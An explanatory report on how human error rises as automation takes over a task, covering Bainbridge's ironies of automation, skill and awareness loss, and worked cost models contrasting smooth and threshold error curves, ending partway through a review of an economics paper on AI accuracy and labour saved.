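# Threshold and Smooth Models of Human Error under Automation

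## What it means to lose understanding of an automated task

Automation rarely removes people from a task altogether. A machine takes over part of the work, and somebody does the rest or watches the machine and steps in when it fails. Some cars, for example, hold their own lane and speed on a motorway, so the driver has little to do for most of the trip. When the car reaches roadworks that its software cannot handle, an alert sounds and the driver, who may have been reading a magazine, has to steer again. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports that the first such system approved under British guidelines gives the driver ten seconds to take over.

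A driver who takes over from an automated system can make mistakes that someone who had been driving all along would not. How such mistakes increase as machines take over more of a task is an open question. If errors rise gradually with automation, an organisation that automates slightly too much will have slightly more of them, but if errors jump once people no longer understand what is happening, one small further step can add many. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have discussed this loss of understanding for over forty years, and in 2025 and 2026 economists began to build related ideas into models of AI at work. No canonical paper sets out a sudden jump in the human error rate, though parts of the idea appear in both literatures.

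### Bainbridge's argument

Much of this work goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a very short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It is mainly about control rooms in the process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Its timing was linked to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operator errors had contributed to the accident, and managers, designers and regulators had responded with calls to take human operators out of such systems (Strauch, 2017, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*).

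Bainbridge replied that designers cannot do this, and that trying makes the operator's job harder. A designer who distrusts operators automates whatever can be automated, which removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the rare, difficult ones. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and must also watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

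Automating the easy parts of a task removes the practice they gave the operator. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new output level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. The sense of how much to adjust and when fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may control the plant like a beginner. The rusty operator also cannot easily tell whether a swinging dial means a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction a moment earlier. Operators usually need to take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than an ordinary day. Their knowledge also fades, because people recall what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching does not replace this.

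Bainbridge thought that watching an automated system was no easier than controlling it. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the person cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge therefore ended with the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

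Bainbridge's warning has held up well. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the paper by late 2016, and points to an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people noticed failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored it. But Bainbridge gives only the direction of the effect, that automation makes human performance worse, and even that has exceptions, some of them in her own paper. In one set of studies, manual control gave better results on a single simple loop, while the autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots facing an aircraft emergency planned further ahead with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. Introducing some automation can therefore lower the human error rate.

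Bainbridge also leaves open whether errors rise smoothly or at a threshold. Physical skills "deteriorate", which sounds gradual. But the paper also describes the whole problem as a paradox, in which automation gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", and that sounds more like a threshold.

### Three things a person can lose

Understanding here means knowing how a task behaves and what state it is in well enough to do the task or spot errors in it. It includes practised skill, situation awareness and a mental model of the system, and people lose these at very different speeds.

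Skills fade over months, some much faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation in stages. The pilots still steered fairly well by hand, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (the display that shows pilots which way to steer) switched off. They did worse when they had to work out where they were and what came next without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and a missed approach without a significant error, and four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart. All 16 had trained in this kind of navigation, but none had kept practising it. Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often also made more errors, which suggests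 that following what the automation is doing may preserve some of the skill. The study is small and has no comparison group of pilots from less automated aircraft, so it is better evidence of which skills are weak than of how much automation weakened them.

There is much more data on how fast skills decay. The meta-analysis *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. People who stopped using a skill entirely lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen. Someone who works beside a machine and still does the task now and then should decline more slowly, but the meta-analysis doesn't show by how much.

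Situation awareness is knowing the current state of a system and where it is heading, and a person can lose it in seconds. Researchers usually divide it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Even drivers in full control of a car lose parts of it. The University of Nottingham's *Saw but forgot* (2019) describes simulator experiments in which drivers about to pull out at a junction sometimes had no memory of an oncoming vehicle. In one experiment they failed to report a motorcycle on 16 of 180 memory tests, and in 11 of those cases eye-tracking showed that they had looked straight at it a few seconds before.

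Regaining awareness takes longer, and some parts of it return later than others. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to rebuild the final scene. Their grasp of the layout stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20. The ten-second rule for British drivers therefore leaves little margin. Regaining awareness takes even longer in a process plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

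A mental model is the slowest of the three to be lost. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe it as working knowledge of a system's dynamics, its structure and what causes what. People build such models partly from cues that nobody planned. When paper mills automated and moved their operators from the plant floor to control rooms, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. Somebody who already has a good model may keep it for years, which can hide the problem from an employer. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the early 1980s were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. On that view, an organisation can lose its understanding as those operators retire, even if none of them forgets anything.

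Under automation, people need a model of the machine as well as the task. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 human-factors papers to see what carries over to office work. It defines understanding of an automated system as knowing how it works, what it can do and where its limits lie. This knowledge can grow with use, but use alone does not reliably teach people a machine's limits. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models* (2022) followed 39 new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Over six months their understanding improved on the whole, mostly because they learned the system's limits. Those who began with little knowledge did not improve, some got worse, and one group combined low knowledge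 with high confidence.

Some errors under automation involve no loss of understanding. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes the reviewer who could have caught an error but deferred to the machine from the expert who has not followed the current situation and the reviewer whose competence has decayed. These cases are hard to tell apart from error counts alone, although more practice would help the reviewer whose competence has decayed and do little for the one who defers.

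### Doing the work and checking the work

People who work alongside a machine either do the part it doesn't do or check its work. The same person often has both jobs, but they are worth distinguishing because errors arise differently in each.

People doing a task themselves err by acting wrongly, such as when a plant operator over-corrects or a pilot misses a descent. These mistakes tend to be noticeable, and Bainbridge cites evidence that people in manual control often get enough feedback within a few seconds to correct their own errors.

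A checker errs by letting a machine's mistake through or by rejecting output that was fine. When a mistake gets through, often nothing happens for a while, and the checker learns nothing from it. Lee and Seppelt describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite positioning signal. The navigation system fell back on estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and the electronic chart kept showing the ship on course while it was actually drifting miles away. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours, past lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water, until they ran aground. They were wrong about where they were, and the display didn't show how good its data was. Nothing in the account suggests that they had forgotten how to navigate.

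Noticing a problem is only the first step in checking it. Casner and colleagues also gave their pilots a faulty altimeter and secretly disabled the automatic warnings. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared the reading with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Simkute and colleagues, describes how generative AI shifts knowledge workers from producing content to evaluating what an AI system produced. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. Users face repeated requests for approval and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced developers trust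 that an agent will do what its plan says, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is a position paper and some of its evidence is self-reported, but the pattern is what Bainbridge would have predicted.

Checking with an automated aid can also hide how well people would check without it. In a calculation by Gan and Gan, which uses a model rather than observed reviewers, an organisation with a very informative automated checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works. It therefore sees no reason for routine practice, and it catches only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. For an organisation with a less informative checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent, so the first organisation would look safer on an ordinary day.

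### Error, automation share and the best policy

The *automation share* is the fraction of a task that the machine does, from 0 to 1. The *human error hazard* is the chance that the human makes an error per unit of work they still do. For a checker, a unit of work is one item checked.

The hazard is measured per unit of human work, so it can rise while the total number of human errors falls. Suppose a clerk handles 1,000 insurance claims a month and gets 2 in every 100 wrong, which makes 20 errors. The firm then automates 800 of the claims, and the clerk gets 5 in every 100 of the remaining 200 wrong, which makes 10. The hazard has more than doubled, but the number of human errors has halved. Whether the firm is better off depends on the machine's own errors and on all the costs. The clerk may also understand claims as well as before. If the software took the easy ones, the remaining 200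 are harder, and the hazard would have risen even if the clerk's understanding were intact.

In a *smooth model*, the hazard rises continuously with the automation share. It may rise slowly at first and steeply later, but a small enough increase in automation always brings only a small increase in the hazard. In a *threshold model*, the hazard stays constant, or nearly constant, until the automation share reaches a particular level, then jumps to a higher value because the person has stopped understanding the task. With only a few measurements, a steep but smooth rise can look the same as a jump.

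Deciding how much to automate requires the costs as well as the graph, and the best share is the one with the lowest total cost. If that share lies strictly between 0 and 1, it is an *interior optimum*; if it is exactly 0 or 1, it is a *corner optimum*. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the same language, with partial automation as the interior solution in which workers complete what the machine leaves over. Interior solutions differ in whether a person keeps a substantial part of the task or only a small remnant. This report calls the second arrangement *near-exit*, and Bainbridge's worries about lost practice apply most strongly to it.

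The best automation share can jump from one value to another even when the hazard changes smoothly. Similarly, a firm that always buys from the cheaper of two suppliers will move its whole order when their prices cross, even if the prices change by only pennies. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) contains a switch of this general kind. People in the model double-count information that they and the AI both have, and once the AI is capable enough, relying on it alone gives better decisions than a person assisted by it. No one's understanding collapses at that point, and the switch would never happen if people used the shared information correctly.

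Human error can also jump without changing what a firm should do. Error might jump when the machine does nine tenths of a task, for example, while the firm's other costs make half the best share anyway. A company that goes from half-automated to fully automated in one move may only have recalculated its costs, so the move alone is not evidence that its staff had lost understanding of the task.

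## A worked model: the same costs with a gradual and a sudden rise in error

A small calculation shows how a firm can go directly from no automation to full automation without anyone suddenly losing understanding, and what changes when someone does. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Take an insurance firm deciding what share of its claims work, a, to give to a machine. Its average cost per claim is

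C(a) = w(1 − a) + (κ/2)a² + L[(1 − a)h(a) + am]

Here w(1 − a) is the wage bill, since a clerk costs w for each claim done by hand. The machine costs (κ/2)a², so each additional share of the work costs more to automate than the last. The term in square brackets is the number of errors. Clerks do 1 − a of the work and err at the hazard h(a), while the machine does the rest and errs at a fixed rate m. Every error costs L, whether a clerk or the machine makes it.

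In this example, w is $10, κ is $12 and L is $1,000, so each error per thousand claims costs the firm $1 per claim. If clerks do everything and get 2 claims in a thousand wrong, the firm pays $12 per claim. If the machine does everything, the firm pays $6 per claim plus $1 for each error per thousand claims.

### When error rises gradually

Suppose the clerks' hazard rises in a straight line as the machine takes over, so that h = 0.002 + βa. With β = 0.004, clerks make 2 errors per thousand claims when they do all the work and nearly 6 when they do almost none. The cost curve is then shaped like a bowl, and its lowest point is at

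a = (8 − 1000m)/4

for machine error rates between 0.004 and 0.008. A firm whose machine makes 8 errors per thousand should automate nothing. At 7 errors it should automate a quarter of the work, at 5 errors three quarters, and at 4 or fewer all of it. Each small improvement in the machine moves the best share a little.

With a steeper slope, β = 0.018, the hazard climbs from 2 errors per thousand to 20. The rise is still smooth, but the best share is now 0 when the machine makes more than 6 errors per thousand and 1 when it makes fewer, with no values in between. At 5 errors per thousand, doing everything by hand costs $12.00, full automation costs $11.00, and splitting the work evenly costs $14.50.

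Partial automation is expensive because it raises the human error rate while people still do much of the work. Near full automation, their error rate is very high, but they do hardly any of the work. In this example, clerks' errors rise from 2 per thousand claims handled by the firm to 5.5 when the work is evenly split, then fall to zero when no clerks remain.

The second derivative of the cost, which measures how the curve bends, is κ − 2βL. Rising machine costs bend the curve upward, and a rising human hazard bends it downward. With these costs, the downward bend is stronger once β exceeds 0.006. The lowest cost is then at one end of the curve, so a smooth hazard can still give an all-or-nothing policy.

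Economists have also found the same kind of jump without assuming a jump in human error. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an expert decides how many of a project's automatable tasks to give to a machine and how many to a novice. The machine does each task better, and the qualities of the tasks multiply, so automating one task increases the gain from automating the next, and the expert automates all of them or none. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation*, qualities also multiply, but the worker has a fixed amount of time. Automating one task frees time for the others, which changes the return to automating them, and a firm may have to adopt machines in bundles. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gain from automating a step depends on whether neighbouring steps can join it in one block of AI work, so much of the gain arrives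 only once AI quality passes a threshold.

### When error rises suddenly

The threshold model uses the same costs and the same minimum and maximum hazard, 2 and 20 errors per thousand. The clerks make 2 errors per thousand as long as the machine does less than 0.6 of the work. At 0.6 and above they make 20, because they no longer see enough ordinary claims to understand them.

While the machine makes between 4.8 and 12 errors per thousand, the best share is

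a = (12 − 1000m)/12

which slides up from 0 to 0.6 as the machine improves. Between 2.4 and 4.8 errors the firm should stay just below 0.6, however much the machine improves within that range. Below 2.4 errors it should automate everything.

| Machine errors per 1,000 claims | Best share, gentle slope (β = 0.004) | Best share, steep slope (β = 0.018) | Best share, step at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
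| 7 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | just below 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row for 5 errors shows why a firm would want to know which pattern it faces. The steep slope and the step have the same costs and the same hazard at either end, but the best choice is full automation under one and keeping clerks on about two fifths of the work under the other. Under the step, the best share also changes smoothly as the machine improves over most of its range, so the firm looks just like one whose clerks are gradually getting worse.

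Once the firm crosses the threshold at 0.6, it minimizes its costs by automating every claim. With a machine that makes 2 errors per thousand claims, the firm pays $8.16 per claim just below the threshold. At 0.6 the clerks' hazard rises tenfold on the 40 percent of claims they still handle, which adds $7.20. Before the threshold, moving a claim from a clerk to the machine saved $10 in wages and $2 in expected errors. Now the expected errors cost $20, so moving a claim saves $30. Moving a claim never adds more than $14 in machine costs and machine errors, so every remaining claim is worth moving. At full automation the total falls to $8.00, 16 cents less than the firm paid just below the threshold.

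With a machine that makes 3 errors per thousand, the same move raises the cost from $8.76 to $9.00, so the firm should stay where it is.

The firm should switch to full automation at 2.4 machine errors per thousand, whether the clerks' hazard jumps to 20 errors per thousand or to 50. A firm just below the threshold has clerks who still understand the work, and a fully automated firm has no clerks, so neither has the higher hazard. Moving the threshold would change the switching point. With a threshold at 0.8 instead of 0.6, the machine would have to get down to 1.2 errors per thousand before full automation saved money.

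A step can also raise or lower the best share. If clerks kept making 2 errors per thousand whatever the machine did, the best share would be 0.75 for a machine that makes 3 errors and 0.83 for one that makes 2. The step lowers the first share to just under 0.6 and raises the second to 1. Losing understanding is a drawback of automation, but it doesn't always mean a firm should automate less.

### Leaving people a small remnant

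With the costs used so far, a firm past the threshold always automates the whole task. Near-exit, where people keep only a small part of the task, requires the last step of automation to be very expensive. That is plausible for many tasks, and *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* gives the steep cost of the last step as its main reason to expect partial automation.

If the wage rises to $30 and κ to $50, the machine makes 3 errors per thousand, and clerks lose understanding when the machine does only a tenth of the work, then the machine's best share of the work is 0.94, at a cost of $27.91 per claim. Stopping just below the threshold costs $29.35, mostly because the firm still pays people to do nine tenths of the work.

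At 0.94 the remaining clerks are ten times as likely to get a claim wrong as before, but they handle so few claims that they make fewer errors in total, 1.2 per thousand of the firm's claims compared with 1.8 just below the threshold. The machine makes more errors, however, so total errors nearly double, from 2.1 to about 4.0 per thousand. The firm accepts the increase because it saves $25.20 in wages.

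This optimum is fragile. Full automation costs $28.00, only 9 cents more, and the model includes no fixed cost for employing clerks. If the office, manager and training for the last few clerks cost more than 9 cents per claim, full automation would be cheaper. Near-exit is also the best policy only if the threshold comes early. If clerks kept their understanding until the machine did a fifth of the work, stopping just short of that point would cost $27.20, less than near-exit.

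### Keeping or removing a checker

A checker's errors enter the calculation differently, because the machine has already done the work. Suppose checking costs s per claim and the checker catches a share q of the machine's errors. The checker is worth the money only if

m·q·L > s

Suppose the machine makes 4 errors per thousand claims and a checker costs $2 per claim. The checker breaks even by catching 50 percent of the errors. At 80 percent, the checker prevents $3.20 of losses per claim, and the firm should keep them. At 10 percent, the checker prevents 40 cents of losses per claim, and the firm should remove them or find a way to help them catch more errors.

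This is close to the rule that the quality-control writer W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986 for when a factory should switch from inspecting nothing to inspecting everything (discussed on Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). Deming compared the share of defective parts with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a bad one through. Adding q allows for inspectors who miss defects.

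The decision to keep the checker flips at 50 percent whether q falls gradually or suddenly, but a gradual fall gives the firm more warning. If the firm regularly tests its checkers and their skill is declining gradually, it will see q at 70 percent and then 60 before it reaches 50, so it can respond. If their understanding fails suddenly, the firm may see 80 percent at one test and 10 at the next.

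As the machine improves, checkers become harder to justify, even if they understand everything. At 2 machine errors per thousand, a perfect checker prevents $2 of losses, which barely covers the cost of checking. That cost may rise too. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) also assumes that a mistake survives only if the AI makes it and the person misses it. It proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the cost of getting people to make any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. The results are nearly always right anyway, so their accuracy is very weak evidence of who was checking carefully.

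A firm can also raise q by telling its checkers to be more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's model, at the moment the automated checker failed, the organisation that kept no routine practice could raise its detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent by accepting false alarms on 20 percent of good items instead of 5 percent. In the claims example, that would take a poor checker just past break-even. But if each false alarm cost $10 to clear up, the extra ones would add about $1.50 per claim, and the checker would no longer be worth keeping.

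### When each policy is best

For the threshold model in general, let clerks err at h₀ below the threshold t and at h₁ from there on. Two quantities do most of the work:

a₀ = [w + L(h₀ − m)]/κ and a₁ = [w + L(h₁ − m)]/κ

a₀ is the share the firm would choose if clerks always erred at the lower rate, and a₁ is the share it would choose if they always erred at the higher one. If a₀ is zero or less, the firm should automate nothing. If a₀ lies between 0 and t, the firm should choose a₀ and can ignore the threshold, since crossing it only adds cost. The threshold affects the decision only when a₀ reaches t or more.

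| Policy | Conditions | In the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stop just below the threshold | a₀ is at least t, and the cost just below t is lower than the lowest cost beyond it | Threshold at 0.6, machine makes 2.4 to 4.8 errors per thousand |
| Near-exit | a₁ is a little below 1, and the cost there is lower than just below t | Threshold at 0.1, a₁ = 0.94 |
| Full automation | a₁ is at least 1, and w + L(h₀ − m) is greater than κ(1 + t)/2 | Threshold at 0.6, machine makes fewer than 2.4 errors per thousand |

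No point below the threshold is exactly the best, because a firm could always go a little closer. In practice, it would go as close as it could measure.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The firm in the model knows exactly where the threshold is, which no real firm does. With a machine that makes 3 errors per thousand, stopping just below 0.6 saves 24 cents per claim compared with full automation. If the threshold is slightly lower than the firm thinks, it pays an extra $7.20 per claim, so a one-in-thirty chance of this mistake cancels the saving. A safety margin reduces the risk but also uses up the saving, and a firm that retreats to 0.5 pays $9.00 per claim, the same as full automation. Clerks will also differ in the level of automation at which their errors jump, and averaging over them turns many individual steps into a gradual rise for the whole office.

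The assumption of a fixed machine error rate is also doubtful. A sensible firm automates the easy claims first, so the machine's error rate should rise as its share of the work grows. This can make a mixture of people and machines the best choice. In the gentle example, a machine that makes 3 errors per thousand at every share should do all the work. If its average error rate instead rises steadily from 3 to 5 per thousand as its share goes from 0 to 1, it should do only about 0.63 of the work. With the same kind of steady rise, the choice in the steep example is still all or nothing, and full automation is better than none only if the machine averages fewer than 6 errors per thousand when it does everything.

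The model also assumes that people and machines err independently. For a checker, q has to be the chance of catching this particular machine's errors, which may be ones a person would also make. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a second AI model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows how the decision to remove the person changes when people double-count shared information. If the overlap is moderate, the person should be removed only once the AI is better by some margin, but if it is severe, any advantage is enough.

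It is harder to put a price on errors that harm patients or passengers than on errors in insurance claims, and even if the price is correct, the firm may not bear the full cost. Suppose the insurer bears only 30 percent of the damage and customers bear the rest. From its own point of view, the insurer should then automate everything once the machine makes fewer than about 3.3 errors per thousand, instead of 2.4. Gan and Gan find a similar effect in their model. An organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps so little human skill that it catches 23 percent of errors when its checker fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of the harm.

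A regulator might set a minimum standard instead of a price. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring an organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever its automated checker fails. The requirement adds nothing to costs with their two weaker checkers, because the organisation would keep enough skill anyway, but it adds about 15 percent with the best checker. A minimum standard applies however rare failures are, whereas minimising expected cost gives rare failures little weight.

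The clerks in the model have no way to regain their understanding. If practice could keep their hazard at 2 errors per thousand, its value would depend heavily on the firm's alternatives. In the main example with 3 machine errors, practice would let the firm automate 0.75 of the work instead of just under 0.6, which is worth less than 14 cents per claim. In the near-exit example, it would let the firm automate 0.58 of the work instead of 0.94, which is worth up to $4.32 per claim.

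*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that can invest in a worker's skill by routing work through them, even though an AI system currently does that work better. The firm decides how much to route. With one period, output changes in proportion to the worker's involvement, so the firm fully involves anyone better than the AI and doesn't involve anyone worse. With a second period, in which the AI may fail and the worker has to fill in, the firm may choose partial involvement and build just enough skill for the worker to fill in.

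In the model, the level of involvement that keeps skill constant is γ/(φπ + γ), where γ is the rate at which skill erodes, φ is the rate at which people learn, and π is the chance that the AI fails. If skill erodes and builds at equal rates and the AI fails one time in ten, about 91 percent of the work has to pass through the worker. If it fails one time in a hundred, the figure is 99 percent. *The Institutional Window* (2026) applies the same formula to radiology and concludes that a department's radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the machine. These figures are high partly because the formula treats only AI failures as chances to learn, though people presumably also learn something when the AI works.

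Restoring understanding also takes time. In an example from Gan and Gan, skill fades by 10 percent per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. An organisation that needs a skill level of 1 throughout has to start at 1.372 to avoid falling short before the training helps. Retraining people after something goes wrong doesn't improve the decisions they make before the training takes effect.

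### Thresholds in published models

The closest published relative of the threshold model is probably the one that Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built to predict when human capability collapses. It follows a person's capability, H, and the share of work they delegate to AI, D, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

People learn from the work they still do, and they learn very slowly if they have almost no capability to build on. They forget in proportion to what they delegate. Delegation grows when the AI's capability, K, exceeds the person's, and when other people are delegating. As long as K is below 1, two outcomes are stable. People either keep their full capability and delegate nothing, or lose it all and delegate everything.

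In simulations with many people, average capability stays above 0.80 when K is below 0.80. Average capability falls to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Park and colleagues therefore put the critical threshold at about 0.85, with a range of 0.82 to 0.92 under other settings.

This differs from a step in the human error hazard in several ways. The threshold is in how good the AI is, and the automation share is a result of the model instead of something a manager sets. Capability isn't an error rate, so the comparison would need a further rule to convert one into the other. The figure of 0.85 is only the steepest point on a simulated curve. The underlying equations have a tipping point at K = 1, but random fluctuations cause people to tip before K reaches that value. The population average falls very steeply but continuously.

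The mechanism for a sudden collapse is believable, but the evidence is thin and nobody has yet observed one. Park and colleagues fit their equation to average mathematics scores on the international PISA school tests, using the spread of smartphones and mobile internet as a stand-in for delegation. The scores fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022, a gradual decline with no sudden drop and many possible causes. On those seven data points, their equation scores 1.7 better than a smooth decay curve on AIC, a standard measure for comparing models, and statisticians usually consider a difference that small inconclusive.

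Psychologists have models with real jumps in performance, though workload causes the jumps, not automation. Guastello, Boeh and colleagues (2012), in *Cusp Catastrophe Models for Cognitive Workload and Fatigue*, compare a person under pressure to a loaded beam, which bends gradually if flexible and snaps if stiff. In the model, performance has two stable levels. As the load increases, performance changes little until a critical point, where it drops suddenly. When the load decreases, performance recovers at a different critical point.

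They tested this on students who played a picture-matching game alone and then against an opponent, some of them with a reward for winning. The jump model explained 53 percent of the variation in how scores changed. A linear model of the same changes explained 5 percent, and a linear model of the final scores explained about 13 percent. Some of the jump model's advantage may come from using each student's starting score, which the linear model of changes did not use, because students who start unusually high or low tend to drift back towards the average anyway. When the same researchers looked at fatigue, a linear model that included the starting score explained 59 percent of the variation, compared with 52 percent for the jump model.

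Thresholds can also arise when there are too few experts for the number of cases, even if the experts understand their work as well as ever. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a system that sends its riskier cases to a limited team of experts. When too many cases arrive while the AI is becoming less reliable, no policy can both meet the safety standard and stop the queue from growing forever.

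### The Bayesian automation-risk framework

A more general approach to choosing an automation level comes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They split the expected loss from a decision into three factors:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average size of the loss when harm occurs. The middle factor matters most because it reflects whether somebody catches the failure in time. Under the model's assumptions, it equals the chance that the system carries out a faulty output, which a firm can influence with approval steps, fast alarms and a way to switch the system off.

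One of their examples is a lender with 1,000 applications a month, a 3 percent failure rate and an average loss of $50,000 per harmful failure. With nearly full automation, they assume that 85 percent of failures get through, which costs $1,275,000 a month. With human review, they assume 15 percent, which costs $225,000. If the review costs $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 better off with it. These numbers are also invented, and we can't tell from two points whether the share of failures that get through rises gradually or suddenly between them.

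To find the best level of automation, Srivastava and Sah add the cost of the machine and the cost of oversight to the expected loss, and look for the level A* where the slope of the total is zero:

C′_auto(A*) + C′_oversight(A*) + P(F) × E[S | H] × dP(H | F, A*)/dA = 0

They prove that such a point is a global minimum if both cost curves and the harm curve are convex, meaning that they never bend downwards. In the steep gradual example with 5 machine errors per thousand, the total cost curve does bend downwards. Its slope is zero at a share of about 0.46, where costs are $14.52 per claim, the highest anywhere on the curve. In the step example with 3 machine errors, setting the slope to zero with the clerks' lower hazard gives a share of 0.75, but at that share the clerks have already lost their understanding. The best choice is at the edge of the step, where the slope isn't zero. A manager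 who used the equation without checking the shape of the curves could pick a bad policy, or even the worst one.

The framework also differs from the claims model in how automation affects error. In the framework, the human is a safeguard against the machine's failures, and the chance of harm keeps rising until the work is fully automated. Srivastava and Sah conclude that a steeper rise calls for less automation. In the claims model, people also make errors of their own, which full automation eliminates. That is why a steeper rise in the clerks' hazard moved the best share from 0.75 to 1 for a machine with 5 errors per thousand. Both conclusions can be right, depending on whether the person mostly checks the machine or mostly does work the machine could do.

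Like the claims model, the framework assumes that the machine's failure rate doesn't depend on how much a firm automates. Srivastava and Sah doubt this in one of their cases, the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They suggest that the high level of automation may have discouraged the firm from testing properly. Their open questions include whether the harm curve is logistic, linear or a threshold.

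## A firm choosing how accurate an AI system to buy

The claims example used invented costs. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Wensu Li, Martin Fleming, Neil Thompson and colleagues estimate such costs for real tasks, and they make the fullest recent case for stopping partway. The firm in their model chooses how accurate an AI system to build, and that accuracy determines how much work remains for people. If people could do the whole task for a total wage of W, the firm pays

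C = W(1 − δr) + κ

where δ is the part of the task that AI could do in principle, r is the share of that part the AI actually takes over, and κ is the cost of the AI. A more accurate system raises both r and κ. Li and colleagues apply this to computer vision, so δ is the part of a job that depends on sight, such as looking at an X-ray of a suitcase.

### Why the last points of accuracy cost the most

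To estimate κ, Li and colleagues ran scaling-law experiments, which measure how an AI model's errors fall as it gets more data, training or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). They took an image-recognition model already trained on 500 kinds of object and trained it further on new ones in 80 different set-ups. The set-ups varied the number of kinds to tell apart (2, 10, 100 or 500), the number of pictures of each kind (between 13 and 1,300) and the size of the model (four sizes).

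They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the right answer and very high when it is confidently wrong. The loss followed a curve of the form

loss = c(α/Dˣ + β/Tʸ + σ/Mᶻ + G)

D is the number of training pictures, T is the number of training steps, and M is the size of the model. The other letters are constants that Li and colleagues fitted to the results. The curve explained 96 percent of the variation in results they had held back from the fitting.

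When there are only two kinds to tell apart, y is about 0.4, so halving the part of the loss that comes from too little training takes nearly six times as many steps. Each further halving multiplies the steps by nearly six again but removes only half as much loss as the one before.

In one comparison, the larger model had twenty times the parameters and was trained on four times the pictures for five times as many steps, which took about a hundred times the computing. Measured against perfect performance, the share of labour saved rose from 80 to 91 percent on a two-way choice and from 35 to 75 percent on a 500-way choice. The upgrade is therefore much better value on the harder task.

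### From accuracy to labour saved

The next step is to turn accuracy into working time. Li and colleagues measure the work in a task by the uncertainty that somebody has to resolve, using a quantity called entropy. If n answers are equally likely, the entropy is the natural logarithm of n, which is 0.69 for two answers and 5.56 for 260. An AI system resolves some of this uncertainty and a person resolves the rest. The person doesn't have to remove all of it, because workers make mistakes too, and the firm only requires the accuracy they normally achieve. The share of labour saved is

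r = (H_task − H_AI)/(H_task − H_req)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is the loss that remains after the AI has done its part, and H_req is the loss at the workers' normal accuracy. Suppose a two-way choice starts at 0.69, the AI brings it down to 0.29, and workers normally reach 0.09. The AI has then done 0.40 of the 0.60 that the task requires, and saves two thirds of the labour.

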